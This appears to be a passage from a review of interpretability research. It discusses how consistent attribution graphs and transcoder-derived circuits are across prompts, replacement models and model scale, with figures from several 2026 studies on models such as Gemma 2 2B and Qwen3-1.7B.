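An attribution graph describes a single prompt, so there is no one graph for a task. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew. Larger transcoders could therefore make graphs for similar prompts look less alike, even if the model processed them the same way.

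*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the features behind a probe's output on concepts such as toxicity and sentiment, and reports a core shared across prompts. The graphs for 100 prompts differed outside this core, but the features that best predicted the probe's output appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Like the overlap figures, this ratio needs a base rate. If a random feature appears in 1% of graphs, a feature that appears 21 times as often is still in only 21% of them.

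Even when the graph is fixed, its features can be grouped in very different ways. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) compares two groupings of Gemma 2 2B's graph for the Dallas question. A person put 21 features into five groups, while the paper's program put 458 into eight. Even if the program's groups included all 21, the two selections would overlap by less than 5%. Birardi and Paulo then used each grouping to try to redirect questions about 49 other states to the answer "Austin". The human grouping succeeded for 38 states and the automated one for 40, while random features never did. Two very different descriptions of the "Texas" step therefore worked about equally well, though the program supplied the features to suppress in both cases, so the comparison tests only the features to strengthen.

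A grouping of features can have good labels without showing the mechanism. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group the features for about 200 addition problems. The groups' descriptions scored well on tests of fit, but only 12 of 1,885 named any step of arithmetic. Most named digits in the question.

### A second replacement model

Replacing the transcoder while keeping the prompt is a more direct test of whether a graph comes from the model. Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders with single-layer ones. On one analogy about capitals, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer version and 3.7 with the single-layer version. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer version gave a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into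 features at the first layer.

The shorter graph is easier to read but may misrepresent the order of events. Suppose a neuron in layer 2 switches on whenever a neuron in layer 1 does. Single-layer transcoders need two active features to imitate this, but a cross-layer transcoder needs only one feature in layer 1, which writes both outputs. Training for sparsity favours the single feature, so the graph has one step where the model has two. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small Boolean model with a known circuit, where the transcoder matched the model's behaviour but replaced a deep chain of steps with a sum of shallow ones.

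Patel and colleagues compared transcoder features with Gemma 2 2B's own neurons on 100 questions about capitals. Their labelling program found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of the transcoder graphs. It placed 60% of the transcoder features in groups but only 22% of the neurons, and the neuron graphs lacked some intermediate steps. When the question asked for the capital of the state containing Burlington, the transcoder graph had a "Vermont" group but the neuron graph did not. The model may still have neurons for Vermont that the program failed to label.

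These comparisons all use different kinds of replacement. None tests whether two transcoders of the same design, trained from different random seeds, give the same graph. They may not, because sparse autoencoders often learn different features from different seeds.

### The largest model tested

Qwen3-1.7B appears to be the largest model in which anyone has tested uniqueness directly, by checking whether separate sets of components can each perform the task. That test covered 11 questions and 12 neurons per question. Other work on larger models comes close. Wu and colleagues repeated circuit searches on new samples in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which measures repeatability rather than uniqueness. Shilov and colleagues tried every subset of the six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, but those neurons are a single group in six of the model's layers.

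Tracing a circuit in a larger model is easier than testing whether it is unique. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) traces feature circuits in models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters but does not check for alternative circuits. It also uses different kinds of transcoder at different model sizes, which alone could make the circuits differ. Such checks are missing partly because of the compute required. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours for their 75 copying circuits, in models no larger than 1.4 billion parameters.

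Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders can't say exactly how much larger those models are than Qwen3-1.7B. A model with one trillion parameters would be nearly 600 times as large. The five Pythia models provide the most systematic evidence on how circuits change with scale, but the largest is only 20 times the size of the smallest.
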